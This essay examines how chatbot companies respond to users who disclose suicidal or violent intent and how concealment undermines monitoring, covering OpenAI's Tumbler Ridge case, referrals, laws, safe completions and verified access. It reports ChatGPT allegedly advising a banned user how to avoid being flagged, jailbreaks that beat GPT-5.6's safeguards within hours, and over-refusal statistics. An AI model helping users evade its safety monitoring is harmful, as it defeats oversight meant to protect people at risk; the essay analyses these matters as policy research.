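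O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's response in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold then required. Some of its safety staff had wanted to alert the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

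On the first account, the user wrote plainly enough for a program to flag the conversations and for people to judge them serious. The process stopped at the decision about whom to tell, so concealment can't explain what happened.

OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who come back, but it missed the second account. The company found that account only after the attacker's name became public, and then shared it with the police.

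A banned user learns that someone has noticed, but without a referral, other people may not find out. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that most enforcement happens directly between the company and the user. A ban may be enough for someone who was joking or venting, but a user with a serious plan learns to be more careful and can open a new account.

In September 2026, the magazine Mother Jones published an article by Mark Follman, who had reviewed large parts of the attacker's chat history. The article suggested that ChatGPT had helped the attacker learn how to avoid being flagged. According to Vennavally-Rao's summary, the attacker used the second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first, and ChatGPT explained the flag and advised on how to avoid another. ChatGPT refused some later requests. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s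 ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the article does not describe its sources.

OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, so outsiders can't tell whether the attacker evaded the monitor or the monitor raised an alarm that led to no action.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals several months before the letter. A user no longer had to mention the target, means and timing of an attack, and under the new criteria the company would have reported the first account. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police.

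Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* quotes David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, who called OpenAI's promises "cold comfort" and asked for a national minimum threshold for reporting. After the Mother Jones article, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant a bill already before Parliament or a new one (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

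### What can happen to a user

ChatGPT is the easiest case to examine because OpenAI has published more about its responses than most companies. Some of the measures in the table are recent. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would soon be able to end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such conversations.

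| Response | What leads to it | Who outside OpenAI learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | Signs of distress | Nobody |
| Chat ended, account paused | Fixation on violence or on seriously harming someone | Nobody so far; alerts to parents are planned |
| Account ban | Serious breach of the rules | A teenager's linked parents, if the reason was violence |
| Trusted Contact notice | Talk of self-harm that reviewers consider serious | One adult chosen by the user |
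| Parental alert | Possible acute distress in a teenager | Linked parents |
| Police referral | Imminent and credible risk to others | Police |

A helpline message places almost no burden on the user and leaves every decision with them, but it can still put off people who distrust helplines. Kristie Carrier, a Canadian whose daughter Alice died by suicide in July 2025, is suing OpenAI. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports her allegation, which no court has tested, that ChatGPT at first directed Alice to seek help but later echoed her opposition to helplines and said they could feel "downright dangerous".

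A parental alert gives the user much less control. Parents must first link their account to the teenager's. They can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its software and reviewers detect possible acute distress. The alert includes only what OpenAI thinks parents need to support the teenager's safety. Even if it quotes nothing, parents learn that the teenager said something alarming. Many young people already keep suicidal thoughts from therapists because they worry about confidentiality, and the possibility of an alert could deter them from telling a chatbot.

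### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, which the company began to release in May 2026, that gives adults more control over who hears about a crisis. A user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to talk to the contact first. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that it may be serious, the contact gets a short notice that self-harm came up in a worrying way, with advice on how to check in. The notice includes no details of the chat.

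Several of these design choices should make users less afraid to be honest. The user picks the contact, hears about the alert before the contact does, and can remove the contact at any time. But someone who wants to keep a plan secret can also remove the contact, or never choose one.

Few people may know that they have the choice. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the journalist Rhitu Chatterjee asked several users, and none had seen any mention of the feature. A colleague who opened a new account was not told about it either. When she asked about it in voice mode, the chatbot suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company said adoption was good but gave no numbers.

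If one in 20 of the roughly 1.35 million people whose weekly conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent had set up a contact, OpenAI could consider an alert for about 67,500 of them. It would have nobody to alert for the remaining people, who number nearly 1.3 million. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency.

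The people who enrol may also be the ones least likely to hide. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside ran focus groups with members of peer support groups for suicidal people, and the participants liked the idea of choosing someone in advance while thinking clearly. But they were already talking to others about their suicidal thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone, partly because those seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden.

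### Referrals to the police

OpenAI's published criteria for contacting the police concern danger to other people. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes an earlier policy that also separated self-harm from threats to others. Under that policy, ChatGPT steered users who wanted to hurt themselves towards help, while reviewers could report someone who posed an imminent threat to others.

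OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not break the total down by country, type of threat or outcome. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the looser criteria led to more referrals, or how many of the people reported were dangerous.

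The total, about 15 referrals a week, is small for a service with hundreds of millions of users but large compared with the number of government requests for chats. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. A user whose messages reach the authorities may now be more likely to have been reported by the company than to have already been under investigation, though OpenAI doesn't publish how much each referral contains.

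Other companies also report conversations. Markus Brinsa, a consultant who blogs about chatbots, states in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that Anthropic reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks and has published no threshold for doing so. One of the users had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Without a published threshold, harmless users may avoid subjects that would never have led to a report, as they may when moderation rules are secret.

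### What the law requires

Laws on chatbots and suicide mostly require companies to direct users to help. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have and publish a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. It must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, which is the mildest response in the table. The law does not require anyone to alert a relative or the police. People injured by a violation can sue.

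From July 2027, operators will also have to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many of these crisis referrals they issued. That number would fall if fewer users were suicidal, but also if more suicidal users hid it or moved to another service. A regulator that treated a falling number as progress could reward a company whose users had stopped confiding in its chatbot.

Reports to the police are largely voluntary in the United States. Federal law lets communications providers disclose messages when they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require them to. Providers must, however, report child sexual abuse material they find. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2026.

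Canada's privacy law did not require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police either, Global News reported after the Tumbler Ridge attack. Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and establish crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. Setting up a new regulator would take about 18 months after approval, so it could not be ready before the end of 2027. How the bill affects users' candour would depend on what those protocols require, especially whether a company has to tell anyone besides the user.

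### When the model itself withdraws

A user can also lose something by opening up, even if nobody else finds out. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model keeps the conversation going as the user reveals more.

In one study, 43 American therapists and trainees played five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness, a past attempt or a diagnosis of depression. The clients disclosed one per message, and the order varied by client. The therapists put each disclosure into their own words and sent it to OLMo-2-32b, an open model released in 2025. After every reply, they recorded whether the model had named the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the user to seek support, given a specific resource such as a helpline number, or invited the user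 to say more.

The model invited further discussion in only 14% of 829 replies, and it did so less often as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8% at the seventh turn, about a sixth of the chance at the first. The model almost always expressed empathy and told the user to seek support, and it became more likely to name the risk as the user disclosed more.

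Each message in the study added exactly one risk factor, so the researchers can't separate the effect of disclosing more from the effect of a longer conversation. A comparison with equally long chats about something like a house move would show whether the model stops asking questions after a while. OLMo-2-32b is also much weaker than the models most people use now. The therapists were role-playing, so nobody measured whether a real user would have felt rejected or said less afterwards.

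Still, the result bears on proposals to make chatbots end conversations about suicide. The founder of a Canadian AI governance group told The Canadian Press that chatbots should have to recognise suicidal thoughts, point the user to resources and end the conversation. Carrier's lawsuit similarly seeks "hard stops" in conversations about self-harm. A hard stop would prevent a chatbot from drifting into harmful replies over hundreds of messages, as Carrier alleges happened with her daughter. But it would also teach users that mentioning suicide ends the conversation, and some would presumably stop mentioning it. A chatbot could avoid teaching them this by refusing only the dangerous part of a request and continuing to talk.

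### The price of a severe response

Chatbot companies face the same choice between a mild and a severe response that arose earlier with soldiers. In an invented example, a company monitors a group of users that includes 1,000 people at risk of suicide. It detects 90% of those who write openly and none of those who hide their risk. With a mild response, such as a supportive message with a helpline number, 30% of those at risk hide it, and the response helps 20% of the people detected. With a severe response, such as sending someone to the user's home, 60% hide it, and the response helps 30% of the people detected.

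share of all at-risk people helped = (1 − concealment rate) × 90% × share of detected people helped

With the mild response, this is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 12.6%, so the company would help 126 people. With the severe response, it is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 10.8%, so the company would help only 108, even though the severe response is 50% more effective for each person it reaches.

The severe response works better than the mild one only if its concealment rate stays below about 53%. At that rate, 47% of people at risk still write openly, compared with 70% under the mild response. This one-third drop cancels the gain in effectiveness. A better classifier for open cases would not change which response works better, because the 90% applies to both.

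If the company detected 15% of hidden cases instead of none, the severe and gentle responses would help the same number of people, and above 15% the severe response would help more. Severe responses are therefore better suited to monitoring that doesn't depend on users' candour. A chatbot company reads only what users choose to type, so it has more reason to be gentle.

The comparison also leaves out people who were never at risk. If the 1,000 are among 100,000 users and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the rest, 4,950 people get the response by mistake. A helpline number they don't need is a small annoyance, but if a severe response seriously harmed one in 50 of them, it would harm 99 people while helping 108. Human review would reduce the number harmed, but reviewers who read only the chat can be mistaken too.

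### Does fear of a report make people hide?

The figures in that example are invented because nobody has published real ones for chatbots. The most similar service is probably the crisis line. Counsellors on the main American line, now called 988, try to agree on a plan with the caller, but can send emergency services without consent if they think an attempt is imminent. In *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2016), Madelyn Gould and colleagues examined 491 reports on calls of this kind from eight crisis centres. The counsellors got the caller's cooperation in keeping safe on 76.4% of the calls, and sent emergency services without it on 24.6%. (The figures overlap slightly.)

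Most of these callers accepted some help even at the most dangerous moment, and counsellors usually did not have to override them. But the study covers only people who called and said enough for a counsellor to recognise the danger, so it leaves out those who either didn't call or played down their plans because they feared that the police would come.

Unlike 988, Trans Lifeline, a peer support line run by transgender people, does not call the police without the caller's consent. If its callers disclosed more than 988's callers, the policy could be the reason, but the two groups may also differ in other ways, partly because people who distrust the police may choose Trans Lifeline. A fair test would have to assign similar people to lines with different policies, or compare disclosure on the same line before and after its policy changed.

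A California court ruled in 1976 that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten, and many states then passed laws that either require or allow a warning. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across states and years, and estimated that laws requiring a warning increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped telling therapists about violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients and awkward questions. Either would partly defeat the purpose of the laws. But few people who commit homicide are likely to have been confiding in a therapist, so an effect of that size is hard to explain. States that passed these laws may also have differed from others in ways that the comparison missed.

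School monitoring is more like chatbot monitoring, since students type for their own purposes and the software scans what they write. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, more than half of students agreed that they did not share their true thoughts online because they knew someone might be monitoring them. This suggests that the effect extends well beyond people with something to hide, though the answers are self-reported and don't show how many students were hiding anything dangerous.

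The evidence for chatbots is only indirect. Judd and colleagues cite research in which people who used models for mental health support often said their reasons included the illusion of privacy and freedom from stigma. Sophie Rottenberg's mother suspected a similar motive in her daughter. If privacy is what attracts people, some would probably say less once they expected somebody to read their messages. It is unknown how many would do so, or how many currently realise that reviewers may read flagged chats.

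OpenAI could learn more about this than anyone else. It could offer Trusted Contact to randomly chosen groups of users at different times, and compare how openly each group writes about distress before and after the offer. Chat logs alone would not settle the question, because a fall in explicit messages would be as ambiguous as a fall in California's count of crisis referrals. The company would also need a confidential survey asking users whether they had held something back and why, as Knorr and Ammerman asked their participants. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, but Rijo points out that it has not promised to include any particular figures, such as error rates or the number of bans.

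### Telling the police about threats to others

The case for a severe response is much stronger when the danger is to someone else. Suppose 1,000 users are planning violence, and a mild response stops 2% of those detected while a police referral stops 50%. With the same detection and concealment rates as before, the mild response stops about 13 attacks and the referral 180. The referral would remain better unless about 97% of the planners hid. A helpline message is so unlikely to protect a victim that the company gives up little protection by scaring some planners into hiding.

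Potential victims also have no say in how candid the user is. Someone who tells a chatbot about their own suicidal thoughts can reasonably want a say in who else hears of them, but someone planning to kill a child has a weaker claim to that. OpenAI linked to a case of this kind to support its statement that referrals disrupt violent plots. In that case, which Rijo describes, a Brazilian farmer allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

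The same case illustrates the objections. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without the chatbot's replies. A violent remark can read differently beside the reply that prompted it, so leaving out the replies makes errors harder to detect. These dates put the arrest in June, before the quarter covered by OpenAI's figure of 200 referrals, so the case is not evidence about those referrals. The report may have saved a child if the man was dangerous, but otherwise he lost his freedom for nearly two months because of what he wrote to a chatbot.

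Wrong referrals are hard to avoid because real plans are so rare. Suppose that 900 of 900 million weekly users are planning an attack, that the software wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, and that reviewers wrongly refer one in 1,000 of those to the police. The police would hear about 900 harmless people each week. Even if the company also referred every real planner, half of its referrals would be mistaken. OpenAI actually makes about 15 referrals a week, so it appears to apply a far stricter standard, which probably means it misses more real plans.

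Novelists, historians and people with intrusive violent thoughts are among those most likely to be wrongly flagged, and they have good reason to stop writing openly if they hear of cases like the farmer's. Someone who stops mentioning unwanted thoughts of harming a relative also misses the chance for the chatbot to suggest help, which they might have accepted. People who are seriously planning harm can move to a service that makes no reports. The users who keep writing openly would increasingly be people who don't know about the policy, act on impulse or have nothing to hide.

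A company could limit the damage by publicly promising not to send the police to someone who discloses only suicidal thoughts, while warning that it will report credible threats to other people. OpenAI's published rules come close to this. They describe when the company will contact the police, but don't promise that it will never do so over self-harm. Such a promise would be hard to keep in cases like Tumbler Ridge, where, according to Follman, the attacker had uploaded images of both self-harm and violence against others.

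## Which safeguards work even when the user conceals?

Some safeguards work even if the company never notices the user, such as a rule about what an answer may contain, a barrier at a dangerous place, or an offer of help that everybody sees. Others check facts such as a user's age or identity, so they don't depend on what the user says about their purpose. A promise about police referrals, by contrast, matters only to users whom the company has noticed.

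A useful test of all these safeguards is how they handle a user who asks a chatbot to write a farewell letter for a character in a story and gives no further reason. The user may be a novelist, or may be thinking about their own death.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either answer it fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) reports that o3, which was trained this way, fully answered a request for technical details about igniting a fireworks material but refused a slightly blunter request for the same details. The model was judging the wording, which a person with something to hide can control.

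OpenAI's alternative, safe completion, is an output-based safeguard, a rule for judging an answer by its possible effects, whatever the user says it is for. In the first stage of training, a model reads a request together with OpenAI's written safety rules and reasons about how to respond. It can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse and suggest alternatives. Another model filters out unsafe answers, and the new model learns from the rest to respond this way without being shown the rules.

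In the second stage, the model tries out answers and earns a score for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Helpfulness and safety are each scored from 0 to 1. A detailed answer to a risky question might score 1 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety would get 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. Useful alternatives also count as helpful, so the model is rewarded for offering them when it can't do what the user asked.

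OpenAI also changed its rule on wrongdoing, which now depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action rather than on whether the user is seeking advice or instructions. Stated intent still counts against the user, so someone who announces a plan to hurt people is refused even general information. But a cover story should no longer help, so users have less reason to invent one.

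Yuan's team tested the method by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and by comparing o3 with GPT-5, the first model OpenAI released with safe completion. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. On dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, GPT-5's share of safe answers was nine percentage points higher than o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, but safety on these requests also improved between the two versions that differed only in safety training. The remaining failures were also milder. Among unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

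OpenAI's own models did most of this grading, but people who had not seen OpenAI's rules broadly agreed with the models' grades. On a sample of prompts about illicit behaviour, these people rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5's answer more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%.

An independent test, *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), found less favorable results. It tested 20 models on 115 sets of requests, each containing an innocent, an ambiguous and a harmful version of the same task. When models answered an ambiguous request in general terms but stayed on the requested topic, the grader judged 58% of the answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. This shows that leaving out the steps isn't enough, because an overview can still reveal a weak point. It doesn't show that vagueness makes an answer more dangerous,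 since models probably saved general answers for riskier requests. When models turned the request into a safer task and helped with that in detail, only 19% of the answers were judged unsafe.

Uppaal's team also worded each ambiguous request in five ways. The models answered all five versions safely in only 53% of these sets, and gave a mix of safe and unsafe answers in 25%. A rule about outputs should give the same result however the user phrases the question, so these models were still partly responding to the wording. The exact rates may be inaccurate because an AI model did the grading, and its harm ratings on ambiguous requests were further from the human average than a typical human rater's. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested.

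A company can add a separate program that checks answers as the model writes them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one that monitors the model's internal activity. If the model seems about to produce something dangerous, the program pauses the output while a second check determines whether to block it. On a set of difficult cybersecurity cases, OpenAI's monitoring caught 74.9% from the request, 79.8% from the answer and 80.6% overall, so checking the request added less than one percentage point to checking the answer alone. The corresponding figures for biology were 87.7%, 89.7% and 94.8%.

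These safeguards can still fail. A harmful project may consist of many questions that are each acceptable to answer. OpenAI looks for such patterns across conversations, which again requires monitoring users. Determined people also find ways around the rules. In every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, the UK government's AI Security Institute found methods that worked across many forbidden cybersecurity requests, often within hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in the company's own tests of such attempts, its newer GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model.

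### Making dangerous things harder to reach

Means restriction, long used in suicide prevention, makes a dangerous place or product harder for everyone to reach. It works even when people conceal their risk, because nobody has to find out who is at risk. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) combined before-and-after studies of sites where many people had died. Restricting access, usually with a physical barrier, reduced suicides at the sites by 91%, with a plausible range of 79% to 96%. Authorities tend to act after an unusually bad period, so some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, but a fall this large would have been very unlikely without the restrictions.

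Barriers at one site might lead people to go to another. Too and colleagues found almost no change in suicides at similar sites nearby, though the estimate is consistent with anything from a 28% fall to a 38% rise. At other types of site, suicides rose by 19%, which could be chance. An earlier meta-analysis had found a 44% rise nearby, but *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide* notes that in one of the larger studies behind that figure, a 63% rise in the first years became a 20% fall over the longer term. Its researchers thought media reports had probably caused the temporary rise.

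It is harder to show that barriers reduce total suicides. Deaths by the method associated with each site fell by 23% across the wider areas studied, but Too and colleagues found no clear change in suicides overall. Their estimate was a 3% fall, with a range from a 17% fall to a 14% rise. Such sites account for only about 1% of suicides in Australia, so even a perfect barrier at every one, with no substitution, would lower the national total by about 1%. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall that small, so it doesn't show that everyone found another way.

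Obstacles that take time to get around should help somewhat, because the delay may outlast the crisis. In Coppersmith's study, periods of severe suicidal desire lasted 1.4 hours on average.

Evidence about total suicides is stronger for restrictions on products. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reviews and found that bans on one class of highly hazardous product reduced suicide rates. Limiting how much of another product shops could sell at once reduced hospital admissions but had mixed effects on deaths. However, 12 of the 20 reviews were of critically low quality, and the reviews of barriers repeatedly covered the same few sites.

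A chatbot that withholds dangerous information works somewhat like a physical barrier, but is easier to get around. Someone stopped by a barrier has to travel to find a substitute, whereas a user who is refused could find one in seconds with a search engine or another company's model. Withholding information should work better when the answer is hard to find elsewhere, or when a person needs help adapting it to their own situation. GPT-5.6's extra restrictions on biology, for example, cover help with troubleshooting or scaling up risky laboratory work, for which a textbook is a poor substitute.

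The reviews by Too's and Steeg's teams cover physical means, so their effect sizes can't be used to estimate how many deaths a chatbot would prevent by withholding information. But information does seem to influence suicidal behaviour. Too and colleagues note that people may be drawn to a site after hearing that others have died there, which is one reason prevention guidelines recommend that journalists report suicides carefully.

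These safeguards usually inconvenience honest users only slightly. A barrier may spoil a view, and a novelist rarely needs a technically accurate description of a death. But a toxicologist or a nurse who treats self-harm may need the details that a chatbot withholds.

### Help that nobody has to ask for

Some sites with a high risk of suicide have signs with a helpline number, or a telephone that connects to one. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (Cox, Owens and colleagues, 2013) counts these among the four main approaches to preventing deaths at such sites. Anyone who passes can see the offer, including people who have told nobody they are suicidal. The evidence is thin. Too and colleagues found only one eligible study in which encouraging people to seek help was the sole measure, so they couldn't calculate an average effect.

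Wasserman, Hoven and colleagues (*School-based suicide prevention programmes*, 2015) randomly assigned 168 schools in ten European countries, with 11,110 pupils, to a control group or one of three programmes. The first taught every pupil about mental health and coping with crises, partly through role play. The second trained school staff to recognise pupils at risk. The third screened pupils with a questionnaire and referred those whose answers were worrying.

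After a year, 0.70% of pupils in the schools that taught everyone reported a first suicide attempt, compared with 1.51% in the control group. The other two programmes, which relied on someone noticing who was at risk, had no clear effect. This is encouraging, but the numbers were small (14 attempts against 34), and nobody in the trial died by suicide. The result also depends on the pupils' honesty, because they reported the attempts themselves.

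Chatbots could offer something comparable. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) suggest in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that chatbots could strengthen protective factors, such as coping skills, reasons for living and contact with other people. These can protect someone whose risk factors haven't changed, and a chatbot can encourage them without knowing who is at risk. ChatGPT already suggests breaks to teenagers who use it for a long time. Saltz and Leibowicz also warn that a crisis number is not a safety plan, which lists a person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact.

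What worked in a classroom may not work in a chat window, because the pupils met in person and practised with classmates, while a chatbot user may see a single sentence. Transluce and SIM-VAIL tested what chatbots wrote to simulated users, so their results can't show whether real people felt better or sought help afterwards. A company could find out by showing an unprompted offer of help to a random half of its users and comparing how many in each half contacted a service.

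Showing an offer to everyone could help some people who hide, even if its effect is weak. In the earlier example of 1,000 people at risk, a mild response to those the monitor detected helped 126 people, but none of the 300 who hid. If an offer shown to everyone helped 3% of those 300, it would help nine more people. That gain is small and would shrink if people stopped reading a message they saw every day, but the offer would take only a moment of everyone else's attention.

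### Checking facts instead of intentions

A chatbot can't tell an honest explanation from an identical invented one, so a company has to check something besides the explanation.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a programme in which people who prove their identity get fewer refusals on cybersecurity work, where the same skills serve attackers and defenders. Those who can also show that they are defenders may apply for higher tiers. At launch, the highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted version of GPT-5.4. A similar programme for biology vets organisations and what they plan to do. Neither programme allows the most dangerous kinds of help or removes monitoring.

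Developers have to judge how many people to admit, since a short list is easier to vet but leaves most defenders without the tool. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI planned to include thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at exploiting security flaws for wide release.

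Verification establishes who someone is, but a real security researcher can still plan a crime or lose control of an account. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security to use its most capable cybersecurity models. It may also limit access where it can't see how customers use a model, so even verified access relies partly on monitoring.

Safeguards can also use a person's history. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that combines safety signals from separate conversations, and a more cautious setting for users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. Someone who described a plan last week may therefore get more cautious responses today, even if today's message reveals nothing. This still depends on the person having been open once and using the same account. OpenAI's system for recognising returning users missed the Tumbler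 Ridge attacker's second account. Linking accounts more readily could catch more people who return after a ban, but it would also link people who share a computer. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for dual-use subjects because it can flag legitimate security work.

Age is hard to estimate, though easier than intent. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT looks at how old an account is, when and how its owner uses it, and the age they gave. If it predicts that the user is under 18, or isn't confident either way, it applies the stricter rules. A child can no longer get past the check just by entering a false date of birth.

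At this scale, the system's errors could affect millions of people. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system took minors for adults in about 12% of cases. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would give 12 million minors adult settings. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* confirms that some adults have also ended up in teen mode. If the system misjudged a hypothetical 5% of 800 million adults, 40 million of them would get the teenage version alongside 88 million actual teenagers, and nearly a third of the people under its restrictions would be adults.

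An adult misclassified as a minor can prove their age by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, a verification company. Persona deletes the image within seven days and shares only a date of birth or an age prediction, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. That limits the loss of privacy, but someone who came to a chatbot because it felt anonymous may not want to show their face to any company.

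### The letter

The table sets out what each safeguard might do with the request for a farewell letter.

| Safeguard | For a novelist | For a person at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Output-based rule | A scene built around the letter, with invented people and details | The same scene, which is harder to use as a real letter |
| Limit on means | A letter that describes no method | The same letter, with no dangerous information |
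| Support for everyone | A line offering help, which they can ignore | The same line, which they might take up |
| Checks on facts | The full letter, unless the system takes them for a minor | The full letter, unless their age or history triggers stricter rules |

An output-based rule is harder to apply here than in biology, because a farewell letter is dangerous for how it is used rather than for any fact it contains. Uppaal's results suggest changing the task. The chatbot could write the scene in which a sister finds the letter, with a few lines of it quoted. Some novelists would prefer that, but others would have to write the whole letter themselves. Sophie Rottenberg's chatbot refused to write a note but later wrote one. A rule that held at every attempt would have prevented this. But a person at risk can write a letter without help, and the rule doesn't help anyone find or comfort them.

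Limits on access to means have little effect on this request. They matter more for what the user asks next, and a barrier at a dangerous site protects the person regardless of what the chatbot has written.

Checking facts about a user helps only if the user is young or has already said something worrying. OpenAI could ask for proof that the user is a novelist, but a publishing contract is not evidence of someone's state of mind. OpenAI also restricts depictions of self-harm for users it believes are under 18, which would apply to a 16-year-old with a creative writing assignment.

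Only the offer of support treats the person at risk as someone who may need help. It also fails for different reasons from the other safeguards. A message shown to everyone reaches all users, including those who conceal, although many people may ignore it.

### Do honest users pay too much?

Rules that ignore intent restrict honest people because of what a few others might do. If 1% of the people who ask for the letter are at risk, as in the earlier example, the other 99% get less than they asked for. A security engineer or a toxicologist can explain truthfully why they need the details and still get an overview too vague to use. If Uppaal's findings hold for current models, the overview may also be unsafe, in which case the rule restricts honest users without protecting anyone.

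How far this objection succeeds depends on the stakes. Let p be the share of people making a request who would cause or suffer harm with a detailed answer. Let d be the extra harm in each such case, and b the extra benefit of the detail to everyone else. Withholding it is worthwhile when:

p × d > (1 − p) × b

If p is 1%, as in the letter example, the harm must be more than 99 times the benefit. People will disagree about the letter, since nobody has measured how much a well-written one helps a person in danger. If only one in a million people asking about a dangerous pathogen means harm, the harm must be about a million times the benefit, and a detailed answer that helped start an epidemic could well meet that threshold. Most everyday questions fall far below it. The formula therefore supports strict rules on a few subjects but gives little reason for vagueness on others.

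Defenders of safe completion also point out that the alternative was often a refusal, which gave honest users nothing. OpenAI's biology tests show how the balance has changed.

| Model | Safe answers to the most dangerous requests | Safe answers to dual-use requests | Harmless requests not needlessly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
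| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

Over three models, needless refusals fell from about 30% to 1%, which is much better for students and biologists, but unsafe answers to dual-use requests roughly doubled, from 4.5% to 8.9%. These figures cover the models alone, before any separate program checks their answers. Models can improve on both measures at once. OpenAI reports that across its safety tests, GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and refuses fewer harmless ones. Safeguards can still hinder honest users, though. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol's stricter cybersecurity safeguards could get in the way of legitimate work, and let people whose prompts were blocked retry them on a less capable model.

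Verified access is the best solution for professionals, because it gives detailed answers to people who can prove who they are. It helps students, hobbyists and volunteers who maintain a charity's website less, and OpenAI's biology programme admits only organisations. Some of these people will be honest about their purpose but unable to prove it.
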